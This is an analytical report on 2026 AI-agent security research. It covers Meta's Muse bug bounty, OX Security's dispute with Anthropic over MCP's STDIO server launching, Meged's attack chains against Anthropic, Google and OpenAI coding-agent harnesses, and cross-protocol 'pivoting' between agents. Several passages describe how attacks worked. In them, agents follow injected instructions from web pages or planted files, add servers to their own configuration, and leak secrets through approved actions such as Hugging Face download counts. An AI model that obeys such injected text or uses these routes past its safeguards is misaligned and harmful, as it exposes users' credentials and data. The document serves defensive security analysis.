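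In September 2026, Meta handled a researcher's bounty report that an attacker could get into a Muse user's cloud computer, which may hold emails and files. According to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*, Meta first rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest level on its five-point scale. The attacker had to trick the user into asking Muse to process a link, and the user then had to select "allow" on a security notice, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. Meta lowered the rating to SEV-3 and made its warnings more prominent.

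The lower rating has some justification. An attack that needs two actions from the victim will work less often than one that needs none, and a permission prompt would be pointless if the company had to ignore the answer. But a user who wants a web page summarised has little idea what selecting "allow" could do, and the attacker has made the prompt appear during an ordinary task. By changing the warning, Meta seems to have accepted that users didn't understand it well enough. A programme that excludes every attack requiring a click would miss designs that rely on users' consent without giving them a way to judge the risk.

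### What the price lists reward

An August 2026 version of Meta's *Payout guidelines* lists one group of rewards that appears to be for AI products: up to $130,000 for access to a user's private content, up to $20,000 for triggering a dangerous action or changing sensitive data, and up to $5,000 for "prompt smuggling". Sheasha also gives $130,000 as the maximum for a prompt injection in Muse that affects one user.

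Google ranks these harms the other way round, with more for an unwanted action than for stolen data. Microsoft's top rewards go to code injection, at $30,000. It pays at most $12,000 for information disclosure and $8,000 for "inference manipulation", which seems the closest match to prompt injection. A submission that fits several categories earns the highest single reward among them, so an agent hijack should pay more if it also exposes data, and more again if it lets the attacker run code. (For comparison, Mozilla's 0DIN, which buys flaws in other companies' AI products, offers $5,000 to $15,000 when an attacker gets an app to run unauthorised commands.)

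Published maximums are a poor guide to what a researcher will receive. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan attacked agents that work with code projects on GitHub, using prompt injection to steal access keys and tokens, much as in the issue-tracker example. Anthropic paid $100, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of the companies published an advisory or obtained a CVE.

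The $100 matches the reward Anthropic's policy sets for reports that lead only to a documentation change, though this may be a coincidence. If companies often respond to trust-model failures by telling users to configure their agents more carefully, researchers will often receive rewards of this size.

### What Meta paid for in Muse

On 2 November 2026, Meta disclosed the Muse bounty's results so far. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* reports that Meta had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings out of more than 630 submissions.

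The valid share is therefore about 10 percent. If each finding earned one reward, the mean reward was about $18,750. Excluding the largest, $300,000, the other 63 averaged about $14,300. eWEEK describes five awards totalling $531,000, which leaves an average of about $11,300 for the other 59. Even these lower averages are high for Meta. In 2024 its whole programme rewarded nearly 600 of nearly 10,000 reports and paid more than $2.3 million, according to Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025). That is about 6 percent of reports, and about $3,800 per rewarded report.

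The private phase may explain some of the difference. The $300,000 flaw dates from about four months before launch, so the totals include findings by researchers Meta had invited, who presumably send in fewer worthless reports than the general public. Meta may also still have been assessing some recent submissions. The figures suggest that a company can open an agent to outside testing without getting more bad reports than it can handle, although 64 findings in one well-funded product are limited evidence for other companies.

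The $300,000 flaw was in Muse's login check, not in a language model's behavior. A local proxy, a program that passes on web requests, added a header to each request, and the login check trusted any request with that header. After a system migration added a second proxy, requests from outside could also arrive with the header. The researcher used this to reach conversations and access tokens on test machines belonging to Meta staff. Meta shut the service down and stopped treating local requests as inherently trustworthy.

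eWEEK classes this as an authentication failure, which it was. It was also a trust-model failure, because outsiders had become able to send the trusted header. What made it easy to reward was that Meta owned every part of the chain and could remove the faulty assumption by itself.

Meta paid one of two $90,000 awards for a semantic flaw in its Muse agent. A malicious web page imitated messages from Muse's own browsing tool, so the agent treated the page's instructions as more authoritative than web content and performed actions that its safeguards should have blocked. Meta reports that its classifiers now catch the original attack and 100 variations. As eWEEK points out, no independent party has confirmed this, and Meta did not give a false-alarm rate.

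The other three awards were for more familiar problems. Meta paid $90,000 for a flaw that let specially formatted text bypass a filter meant to hide one-time passcodes in email, $50,000 for one that let a malicious Android app load the attacker's page in a privileged part of Muse, and $1,000 for a Mac flaw that required access to the victim's computer.

Meta's description of Muse may make prompt injection reports easier to judge. Sheasha writes that Meta designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack. The harness runs in an isolated part of the machine and has no access to real credentials, and all outside communication passes through a component that the agent cannot override. A researcher who gets past one of these barriers can point to a specific promise that Meta failed to keep, whereas the developer in the issue-tracker example had no such promise to rely on.

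### Which kinds of flaw each programme covers

All five companies pay for coding errors in their agents' software, though OpenAI handles them mainly through its security bounty. Anthropic's rules fit these errors best, since Anthropic says its bounty is for finding vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code.

OpenAI and Meta openly accept semantic flaws that harm a user. Google accepts them based on their effects, regardless of what it calls them, and Microsoft accepts them if they affect someone other than the attacker. Anthropic's position is the least clear. Its policy excludes issues with a model's content and responses and does not mention prompt injection. However, it dropped the old unpaid programme's ban on adversarial testing of models, and TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports that Anthropic now treats data theft by prompt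 injection as reportable. A researcher who can demonstrate stolen data should probably submit the report, but can't predict the reward.

No programme lists trust-model failures as a category. The companies cover those within their own products, such as the trusted header in Muse, and those that cause a harm they already pay for. OpenAI comes closest to covering the rest, because it names MCP and also accepts harmful agent actions not on its list, as long as the harm is plausible and material. If the agent in the issue-tracker example belonged to OpenAI, the leak would qualify, provided it worked at least half the time and the test broke neither service's terms. Meta might pay a large sum for the same leak through Muse. Microsoft could reject it because of the user's configuration, and Anthropic because of the permissions the developer granted.

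In each case the company would pay the researcher for demonstrating a hijack and treat the setup that made it possible only as background. If a new model cuts the hijack's success rate from 60 percent to 8 percent, the leak no longer qualifies for OpenAI's programme, even though the agent's permissions have not changed.

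## Who is responsible when the flaw is in the protocol's design?

The bounties at the five large AI companies cover those companies' own products. MCP is a shared standard, and a weakness in its design can affect every product built on it. In January 2026, OX Security reported such a weakness in how MCP starts local servers. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected and that each application's developers were responsible for using it safely. Twelve products have since received CVEs because of OX's research, but the code they share has none.

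Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, but it was still maintaining the reference SDKs the following April, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. An SDK, or software development kit, is ready-made code that developers build into their own clients and servers. MCP has official SDKs for ten programming languages.

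### What the MCP project accepts as a vulnerability

Anyone who finds a flaw in the specification or an official SDK can report it privately through GitHub. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* tells researchers to file the report with the affected component. That component's maintainers then check whether the other SDKs have the same flaw, which is common because the SDKs implement the same patterns. The maintainers try to release all the fixes and advisories together, since an advisory for the Python SDK could otherwise show attackers how to exploit the Java one. They raise defects in the specification with the specification's maintainers. GitHub assigns the CVEs.

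The policy covers protocol-level flaws, authentication or authorisation bypasses, injection and other coding errors, sandbox escapes, session hijacking, leaked tokens, and access by one customer to another's data. "Protocol-level" could include design flaws, but the project limits the scope with a trust model and a list of intentional behaviours, both in SECURITY.md. Behaviours on that list are not eligible as vulnerabilities.

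One of the most common entries concerns the STDIO transport. The client and the local server it starts may run with equivalent privileges, and the SDK doesn't defend either from the other. A malicious server can already run any code because somebody has started it, and a malicious client has full control of the process it started. If a flaw only lets one crash or stall the other, the project treats it as an ordinary bug. The flaw becomes eligible if an attacker can reach the same code over a remote connection or use it to escape a sandbox. Anyone who runs servers with reduced privileges has to enforce that limit separately, because the transport "is not a sandbox".

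The project also seems to have narrowed its rules for reference servers, the example servers it publishes to show how MCP works. In an apparently older version of the rules, Model Context Protocol paid nothing for flaws in these servers but offered a bounty for the SDKs that Anthropic maintained, with reports going through HackerOne. The apparently later version, also titled *Security Policy*, accepts no vulnerability reports about the examples and sends SDK reports to GitHub. It doesn't mention a bounty, and neither does Model Context Protocol's policy for the Python SDK. Both versions exclude the servers because they are teaching examples and unfit for production. Developers do copy examples, though, so a flaw in one can end up in a real product without any advisory warning people.

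### How a setting becomes a command

An application's configuration specifies how to start a local server. It contains a command, such as the name of the Python interpreter, and a list of arguments, such as the file that holds the server's code. The application passes both to the SDK, which has the operating system run the command and only then tries to exchange MCP messages with the new process. If the process is not an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but the command has already run.

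This is harmless when the developer wrote the configuration, since she could have run the program anyway. It becomes dangerous when an application lets someone else write it. For example, a company might host an agent-building tool on a web server, with a settings page where users can add MCP servers. Anyone who can reach that page can name any program, and the company's machine will run it with the tool's privileges, which may include keys to databases and other services.

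The STDIO policy describes possible attacks between a client and a server once both are running. In this case the attacker is a third person who chooses what to run, so the policy doesn't quite settle it.

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes 17 findings and sorts them by how the attacker reaches the configuration. In 11 of them, the product accepted a command directly through its settings or network interface. Some of these products required a login, but one of them, Bisheng, let anyone register. Two more, Flowise and Upsonic, allowed only certain commands, but an attacker could use an allowed command's arguments to run a different one. Another three had no visible STDIO option but still processed STDIO entries.

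The last finding concerned Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent. The victim copied a harmless-looking prompt from a malicious website into the editor. When Windsurf fetched the site, it received different content with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and added a new server to its own configuration file, and the command in that entry ran immediately. OX calls this "zero-click" because the user did nothing further after submitting the prompt.

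Only the Windsurf attack depends on a semantic flaw. Each of the other 16 findings, viewed on its own, looks like an ordinary coding error, because the product's developer failed to check who could enter a command. OX sees them together as a single failure of the trust model in the design that all these products share. Much of the dispute is about which description is right.

### From one research tool to Anthropic

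OX's research began in November 2025. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that the researchers came across the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users configure their own MCP servers. They entered a command for a fake server, and the command ran even though the server failed to start. They first suspected LangChain, whose adapter connects GPT Researcher to MCP, but traced the behaviour to the MCP project's own code.

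OX Security contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that quotes OX's full report, Anthropic replied that the behavior was an explicit part of how STDIO servers work and that the design "does represent a secure default". LangChain said that an application's author has to check input from untrusted sources. FastMCP, a library for building on MCP, said that the specification calls for starting a process.

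Nearly everything known about Anthropic's reasoning comes from OX. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* noted that "expected" was the only word Anthropic had put on the record, and that the company had not answered VentureBeat's questions. ITPro quotes Anthropic telling OX that the report was invalid because the user must approve a change to a file. That reply would fit a code editor that asks before editing its configuration, but not a web form that makes changes without asking, so Anthropic was probably responding to a different part of the research.

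After OX's first report, Anthropic changed its security guidance to say that STDIO adapters "should be used with caution", but did not change the code. OX later told Anthropic that it intended to publish, and Anthropic did not object. The findings came out on 15 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*.

### What OX counted and what it estimated

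Accounts of the research give different numbers of CVEs, mainly because the list kept growing. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* announced ten in April, but its table lists only nine distinct identifiers because two products, Bisheng and Jaaz, share one. The Hacker News (2026) added Flowise, which makes ten identifiers for eleven products. OX's advisory now gives Jaaz its own identifier and adds LangBot, for a total of twelve. The other five of its 17 findings have no CVE.

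The advisory also lists five CVEs that other researchers obtained for similar flaws, including one in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own testing tool. These bring the total to 17 CVEs, which coincidentally matches the number of OX's findings.

OX ran commands on six live services with paying customers, and got a test version of a malicious server into 9 of the 11 MCP marketplaces it tried. It also found 7,374 publicly accessible servers through Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet, and more than 915 public copies of LangFlow, a tool for building agents. Finding a server in a search doesn't prove that an attacker could run a command on it.

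OX's estimate of "up to 200,000" vulnerable instances is about 27 times the Shodan count, and OX doesn't explain in its announcement how it got from that count to the estimate.

The 150 million downloads appear to be a sum. flyingpenguin lists 73 million for the Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM (software that connects applications to many models) and 22 million for FastMCP, which comes to 152 million. The last two depend on the SDK, so one installation may count twice, and automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. The total gives some idea of how widely developers use the code, but very little idea of how many applications are open to the attack, which works only on those that let a stranger fill in the command.

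### Would one change to the SDK have been enough?

OX argues that a single change to the SDKs would have protected everyone who builds on them. A dozen products from unrelated teams had much the same flaw, which suggests it is easy to introduce. A developer who builds a settings page passes the user's entries to an SDK function, and nothing warns her that this gives the user control of the machine. The researchers told ITPro that "developers are not security engineers", and they thought it unrealistic to expect tens of thousands of them to discover the danger separately.

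Flowise is OX's best evidence. Its developers knew about the risk and did roughly what Anthropic says applications should do, by restricting the commands and removing special characters from the input. OX got past these checks in one step.

According to flyingpenguin, OX proposed four changes, and Anthropic declined all of them:

- The SDK would start only servers described in a manifest, a list prepared in advance, so users could choose a server but not type a command.
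- The SDK would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" before the SDK accepted arguments that can vary.
- Marketplaces would require manifests signed by a developer whose identity somebody had verified.

The Flowise case is a problem for the second proposal because a list of permitted commands failed there. A similar list in the SDK would probably fail too, since many MCP servers start through general-purpose programs that can run almost anything. A manifest would suit a web service that offers a few standard servers, but it would seriously limit a desktop application whose users want to connect servers its developer has never heard of. Signatures would show who published a server, but the publisher could still be malicious.

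The "dangerous mode" switch seems the most practical of the four. It wouldn't block any attack, and developers in a hurry would copy it from an example without thinking. But it would be easy to add, it would warn developers of the danger when they create it, and code reviewers could search for the switch.

The case for Anthropic begins with the function's purpose, which is to start the program it receives. A command's text is the same whether the developer or a stranger typed it, so the SDK cannot distinguish between them. Only the application can identify its users and determine which of them should be allowed to install software. A software developer commenting on the Tom's Hardware article noted that even a reliable check that a command starts a genuine MCP server would do little good, because an attacker who controls the command can also write the server and put the malicious code there.

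Many older tools also take commands from text files, and Hirschberg (2026) lists many of them in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*. Jupyter, which many data scientists use to run code, has started programs named in a configuration file since about 2015. The package manager npm runs commands that come with the packages it installs, and in 2025 the Shai-Hulud worm used this feature to spread through more than 795 packages.

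Hirschberg's best example is Git, the standard tool for managing source code. Git runs scripts that it finds in a particular folder, and this is not considered a vulnerability. CVE-2024-32002, which has a CVSS score of 9.0, was a vulnerability because it let a malicious repository write into that folder while a user was copying the repository. The flaw was in how an outsider's text reached the folder. By the same reasoning, the flaw in the MCP case is in LangFlow's open settings page, not in the SDK.

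Smimite reaches the same conclusion in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*. Smimite's team, which makes the security-compliance product CISO Assistant, audited the product's MCP server in response to OX's advisory. The server never launches other servers, so it could not have the flaw. Smimite considers OX's finding serious but thinks the phrase "the core of MCP" overstates the problem, because the mistakes were made by the applications that launch servers.

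Hirschberg is chief technology officer of ARMO, another security vendor, and Smimite's company ships software built on MCP, so both have some interest in the matter. Their distinction is still a good one, and it makes OX's headline look too broad. But Hirschberg accepts that the research is sound and that the affected products had real bugs.

But his comparison works less well for web applications. He ranks MCP's safeguards in the middle of his list because Claude Desktop and Cursor ask the user to approve each server and then need a restart. A web service built on the same SDK has neither safeguard unless its developer adds it.

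He also points out what agents have changed. Tools that take commands from files rely on a person to look at the file first. An agent that can write files may alter one after reading a malicious web page, as Windsurf's did. Hirschberg would like MCP to copy direnv, a tool that ties the user's approval to the exact contents of a file and asks again after any edit. (This wouldn't catch a rug pull in which the server changes and the configuration stays the same.)

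OX has outside support too. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told Infosecurity Magazine that the research exposed "a shocking gap" in basic AI infrastructure. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) advises against treating MCP's risks as isolated problems to patch at the interface or endpoint, and calls for rework starting with the protocol's design. That passage is about agents that call new tools, trust one another's output and share context, so it supports OX's general approach more than its specific complaint.

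On this evidence, the developers of the affected products were responsible for the flaws, and the SDKs' maintainers for making them so easy to introduce. Even if Anthropic is right that the SDK works as intended, it has good reason to put a warning in the code, where developers would see it.

### What happens to a report about a design

A CVE applies to a product and a range of versions. This works well for LiteLLM, whose users can look up the CVE and install version 1.83.7. The SDKs have no fixed version, because their maintainers don't think there is anything to fix. OX therefore had to report the consequences to one project after another, and made more than 30 disclosures. The table shows some of the responses.

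| Recipient | Role | Response | CVE from OX's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Maintains the MCP SDKs | Expected behaviour; changed its guidance | None |
| LangChain | Adapter between agents and MCP | Application authors must check input | None |
| FastMCP | Library for building on MCP | Starting a process is by design | None |
| LiteLLM | Connects applications to models | Fixed the flaw | CVE-2026-30623 |
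| Upsonic | Software for building agents | Added a warning | CVE-2026-30625 |
| Cursor | Code editor | User must accept the configuration change | None |
| LangFlow | Tool for building agents | Acknowledged the report after 66 days | None |

According to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the researchers reported the flaw to LangFlow's maintainers on 11 January but got a direct acknowledgement only on 18 March, after repeated attempts to reach them. LangFlow was among the most exposed products in the study because an attacker didn't need to log in.

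OX's advisory gives a partial list of 13 projects that rejected its reports because they considered the behaviour expected. Some maintainers said users were supposed to be able to run code. Others said they supplied only the transport, or that the code ran in a sandbox. OX agrees that a sandbox can protect other users' data, but notes that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or disguise the source of other attacks.

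Most of these answers shift responsibility towards the user. Anthropic and LangChain assign it to the application, and Cursor assigns it to the person who clicks "accept". OX found that people could accept such an edit without knowing what it contained or what it was for, so the user, who is last in this chain, may be the least able to judge the risk.

The lack of a CVE for the SDKs also affects future products. A developer who starts building a settings page today can check the SDK against a database of known vulnerabilities and find nothing about this danger. She might still learn of it by reading Anthropic's guidance or a CVE for somebody else's product.

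The MCP project's disclosure process could have handled a fix well, because it was designed for flaws that several SDKs share. But maintainers begin coordinating a fix only once they accept that there is a defect. A researcher who disagrees with them about the design can take a proposal to the project's Security Interest Group, which is a sensible place to discuss a change that might break existing applications. This route is less attractive to bounty hunters, because a proposal doesn't bring a CVE and the project's current policies don't mention payment.

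### Has the design changed since?

On 28 July 2026 the MCP project released the largest revision of the standard since its launch. The four main SDKs supported it by the end of that day, according to *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026). Much of the revision concerns servers that clients reach over the internet. For example, authorisation now follows OAuth, a common standard for granting access.

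SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarises an assessment by the internet company Akamai, which found that the revised protocol removes some risks, including those from server-initiated prompts, but creates others. Because each request now stands alone, clients hold information that servers used to keep, and an attacker may be able to tamper with it. A request can also carry one instruction in its header and another in its body, which may get it past a security control that reads only one of them.

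Neither account mentions any change to how clients launch local servers, and the project's security policy still doesn't protect the two sides of an STDIO connection from each other. Kale, who builds agent systems for companies, and Akamai both conclude that the revision makes developers responsible for more of the security work. OX had objected to giving developers that responsibility for local servers.

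The Security Interest Group's scope now includes process isolation for STDIO and ways for clients to verify the programs they start. The group also works with the SDKs' maintainers on shared security defaults. OX's complaint was largely about such a default, so the project can reconsider it through the group without first agreeing that it is a vulnerability.

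## What happens when each step is safe but the sequence is not?

An attacker can sometimes steal secrets from an AI agent through a series of actions that its harness has approved one at a time. In 2026 Elad Meged, an engineer at the security company Novee, showed this with coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he tested the three companies' own code projects with their default settings. Unlike the STDIO dispute, which was about one function in shared code, Meged's attacks depended on how several decisions inside a harness combined.

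These agents run as automated jobs on GitHub, starting when someone opens an issue or proposes a code change. Nobody is there to approve their tool calls, so the harness approves them in advance, using its maker's lists of safe commands, files and websites. The attacker's instructions reach the model through indirect prompt injection, which Meged calls "just the delivery mechanism". He says the vulnerabilities are in how the harness decides what to trust. Novee works on automated security testing and benefits from such findings, but advisories from Anthropic and Google confirm important parts of his account.

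### Three rounds against Anthropic

Claude Code Action is Anthropic's package for running Claude Code in GitHub jobs. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on Meged's August talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes three rounds of attack and repair over about three months.

At first the harness let the agent run certain Git commands if they passed 23 checks for signs of an attack. The checks looked for characters that can add a second command to a permitted one. Meged got past them without those characters, because one permitted command had an option that named another program to start. The option passed the checks as a harmless argument, and Git ran the program. He could then take the access keys stored for the job. Anthropic responded by removing most of the agent's access to the command line.

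Claude Code still approved more than 40 commands automatically because they only read files. A separate list confined such commands to the project's folder but included only a few of them, so the agent could use the others to read files anywhere on the machine. Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model (the attacks it sets out to prevent) and that it had never intended the restriction as a security barrier, though it would be interested in a way to steal data. Meged found one in an option in the package that copied every tool result into a summary of the job, which published the secrets. Anthropic fixed that leak, but the agent could still read the files.

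For the third round, Meged used Claude Code's web tool. To let agents read technical documentation, the tool fetched pages from about 98 sites without asking for permission. One of these sites was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish an AI model and see how often people download it. An attacker could direct the agent to fetch particular files and work out a secret from the changes in their public download counts, without the agent contacting a server the attacker owned.

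Anthropic's advisory, which GitLab republished as *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), attributes this flaw to the approval of a whole domain, including pages an attacker controlled. Requests to those pages also bypassed any limits the user had set on the agent's tools. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163.

Each approval had a sensible reason. Reading a file does no harm if its contents stay with the agent, maintainers want a summary of what a job did, and a coding agent needs documentation. But after each of the first two repairs, the agent could still read secrets and send them out through an approved action. The issue-tracker leak needs the same combination, but there the harness maker could blame the developer for connecting the tools, whereas here Anthropic had chosen the defaults itself.

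Meged told Help Net Security that the fixes were neither inadequate nor lazy. Anthropic paid him in every round, but he thinks paying for each bypass can make a problem look closed when the exposure remains.

### What Google and OpenAI trusted

Google's package for GitHub runs its coding agent, Gemini CLI, in much the same way. Google gave the agent's process a copy of the job's settings with the access keys removed, but the parent process still held the original settings, and the agent could read them. A list of permitted commands should have prevented this, but the harness did not enforce it when the agent ran.

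Google's advisory, listed in the vulnerability database OSV as *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), confirms that Gemini CLI ignored such detailed lists in the mode that approves every tool call. It also describes how, when no person was present, Gemini CLI automatically trusted its working folder and loaded settings from it, even if a stranger had supplied the contents. Either problem could let an attacker run code on the machine. Google credited Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security.

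Meged attacked an OpenAI job that used the company's coding agent, Codex, to look for duplicate issues. One agent classified the issue, an ordinary program checked the classification, and another agent then applied a label using a GitHub access token. OpenAI had been careful to give the classifying agent no tools, according to the notes on the talk, but both agents worked in the same folder. The classifying agent could evidently still write to that folder, and it left an instruction file there of the kind Codex loads at the start of every run. The classification passed the program's check, and the labelling agent followed the instructions in the file.

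OpenAI split the job into two jobs, each with its own copy of the code. It also made the sandbox read-only and added the instruction file to the sandbox's protected files.

In all three products, the harness classified something as safe, and a later step relied on that classification where it no longer held. Meged proposes checking again at the point of use. For example, a harness might let an agent read a file freely but stop it from copying the contents to a public page. This seems right, but it is more work than keeping a list, because the harness has to track where information came from and who will see it next.

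### Did Google fix more than a hole?

Meged quotes Google calling its change an "Update to the Trust Model", a description he prefers because it presents the problem as structural. The phrase isn't in OSV's copy of the advisory, but it fits half of what the advisory describes. Unattended jobs no longer trust a folder until their owner tells them to, a change Google made knowing it would break existing jobs. The other half is closer to an ordinary coding error, since the program ignored a restriction that users had set.

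The new default relies on those users to secure their jobs, and under the advisory, they should review every one. If a job handles only trusted input, the owner sets a variable that marks the folder as trusted. If it handles strangers' input, the owner should first follow Google's advice on hardening the job, then set the same variable. An owner could skip the advice and restore the old folder behaviour with one line.

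The contrast with Anthropic is therefore easy to overstate. Anthropic removed most command-line access, which went well beyond closing one hole, and it mentions a planned broad fix for flaws that bypass permission prompts in its bounty rules. OpenAI also dealt with the hand-off itself by removing the shared folder. Google did more to tell users that an assumption about trust had been unsafe, so that they would check their own jobs as well as install an update.

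### Instructions that pass between agents

Meged's chains each stayed within one company's software. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, studies chains that cross from one agent or protocol to another. A company might, for example, use MCP to connect agents to tools and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) to let agents give each other work. Mohiuddin's May preprint, *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), describes an attacker who gets in through one protocol, exploits the trust between protocols, and reaches something available only through another. He argues that the designers of each protocol assumed it would operate alone.

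A translation agent might read a document in which a stranger has hidden a request for customer records, then pass the request to a database agent as if it were part of the job. The database agent would have refused the stranger, but it accepts work from other agents inside the company. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) notes that such an attack is hard to detect because each agent may be doing what its designers intended.

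Mohiuddin published an update in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that Mohiuddin had found server-side request forgery (SSRF) in MCP servers from Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang, and that all five had fixed it. In this type of flaw, an MCP server sends a request to a web address supplied by an agent without checking where the address leads, so whoever steers the agent can reach internal systems that are closed to the internet. Mohiuddin also says that five US federal MCP servers still have unresolved findings.

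Google's advisory credits him. For the other four organisations, Stanciuc relies on Mohiuddin's own account.

In May he predicted that if the problem was structural, teams that shared no code or owner would all produce it. The five fixes fit this prediction, but they don't establish much about MCP. SSRF has been common in web software for years, so one would need to know how many servers he examined and whether similar software without MCP does any better. The JPMorgan case looks like a plain oversight, because its server had two tools that fetched content and only one checked addresses against a list. The other fetched whatever it was given.

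The fixes are also weaker evidence for protocol pivoting than some of the news coverage suggests. As Stanciuc describes the flaws, an attacker could exploit them by manipulating a single agent connected to a single server. The flaws show the damage an instruction could do at the end of a chain, but not that one passed through several agents at JPMorgan or in the French government.

### Is it just prompt injection?

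Markus Vervier, of the security company X41 D-Sec, considers protocol pivoting a form of prompt injection, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*. He has a good case for the start of the attack, because the translation agent has to mistake a stranger's request for its own task. But an attacker who took over that agent with a stolen password could send the database agent the same request, and the database agent would comply. The database agent's misplaced trust is a flaw in the trust model that better resistance to injection would not fix.

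The label affects who has to fix the problem. If the problem is labeled prompt injection, the obvious remedies are a more resistant model or a filter on what the model reads. If it is labeled SSRF, the server's developer has to check addresses. If it is labeled misplaced trust between agents, each task has to carry a record of who asked for it and what that person may do, which probably requires the makers of several products to agree.

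It also affects whether a bounty will pay, since vendors' policies exclude prompt injection more often than unauthorised access to data. An SSRF report also avoids most of the trouble with success rates, because a triager can test many SSRF flaws by giving the server a bad address directly, without a model, and should get the same result every time. NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, the US government's record of the Google flaw, states that the address may come from an attacker or from "a malicious data-driven prompt".

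Mohiuddin reported faulty servers to the organisations that owned them and got fixes. Those organisations might not have known how to handle a report about trust between protocols. But each one repaired only its own server, and the way agents pass tasks to one another did not change.

### Why the scores run from 2.7 to 10

Scores for the flaws that Meged, Mohiuddin and another researcher reported cover almost the whole CVSS scale.

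| Product and flaw | CVSS score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI: trusted folders and ignored command list | 10.0 | Critical |
| Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases: exposure to malicious websites | 9.4 | Critical |
| Claude Code: approval of all Hugging Face pages | 9.1 or 6.0 | Critical or Medium |
| Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases: SSRF | 8.0 or 6.1 | High or Medium |
| Rapid7: flaw reported by Mohiuddin | 2.7 | Low |

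CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, using a fixed set of questions. Some are about the attack, such as whether it works over a network, needs special conditions, or requires an account or some action by a user. The others are about whether the attacker can read data, change it, or stop the system from working. The base score doesn't depend on how likely an attack is or what caused the flaw.

The same cause can therefore get very different scores, since one answer can change the result considerably. Under CVSS version 3.1, an easy network attack that reveals a little information scores 5.3 if anyone can carry it out and 2.7 if it requires an administrator's privileges. Rapid7's 2.7 may have come from different answers. The Gemini CLI flaw got the worst possible answer to every question. An attacker needed no account and no help from a user, and could do serious harm of all three kinds, including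 to systems beyond the program itself.

Assessors can also disagree about a single flaw. Intruder, a security company that tracks vulnerabilities, lists two scores for the Hugging Face flaw in Claude Code, 9.1 under CVSS 3.1 and 6.0 under CVSS 4.0. The difference comes more from the assessors' assumptions than from the versions. The first assessor assumed that the attacker can change data as well as read it, and that no user has to do anything. The second assumed that the attacker can only read data, that certain conditions must already exist, and that a user plays some passive part. If the first assessor had ruled out changes to data, the score would have been 7.5, and also requiring a user's involvement would have lowered it to 6.5. The advisory describes only theft of data, so the lower score seems better justified.

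These differences matter to anyone who uses severity bands to decide what to fix first. Red Hat, which includes an affected version of Claude Code in a product for developers, rated the flaw medium in *Bug 2491853 (CVE-2026-54316)* (2026) and lists the fix as deferred in its record of *CVE-2026-54316*. A score of 9.1 might not have changed the decision to defer the fix, but it would have made that decision harder to justify. Differing scores would also make it hard to set a reward in a bounty program that pays by severity band.

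CVSS has trouble scoring harm that spreads. Version 4.0 rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems that an attacker can reach through it. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) records no harm to other systems from the SSRF flaw in Google's database tool, although attackers usually use SSRF to reach other systems. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-49089 · Google · Mcp Toolbox For Databases* (2026) describes a different flaw in the same tool, which exposed it to an attack that malicious websites use to reach servers on a visitor's own network. That flaw's score of 9.4 does include severe harm to other systems. The harm from either flaw depends on what the company using the tool has connected to it, which Google can't know.

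An agent's settings can affect its security as much as its connections do. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that let other browser extensions make Claude for Chrome read a user's email. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated its severity high under the default settings and critical for users who had set the agent to act without asking. A published CVSS score usually has to be calculated for a single setting.

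OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for software developers, has proposed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to deal with some of this. It combines a CVSS score with ratings of the agent, including how independently it acts, which tools it controls, whether it has memory, and how much its behaviour varies. The same flaw would then score higher in an agent that spends money unattended than in one that drafts text for a person to check. That would suit the Chrome case well. It would not settle the disagreement between 9.1 and 6.0, and assessors could disagree about each extra rating too. It also wouldn't have helped in Meged's second round, because nobody scores a behaviour that the vendor places outside its threat model.

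### New flaws, or old ones by a new route?

Many security specialists see familiar errors here. IANS's *RSAC 2026* (2026), a report from a large security conference, warned that MCP was bringing back known problems such as SSRF and privilege escalation (gaining more access than permitted). An analyst quoted in *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* said the fixes had not changed in 20 years, and that developers should treat whatever a language model passes to a tool as input from a stranger on the internet. The analyst also credited Mohiuddin with naming the pattern, because a name encourages people to design defences against it.

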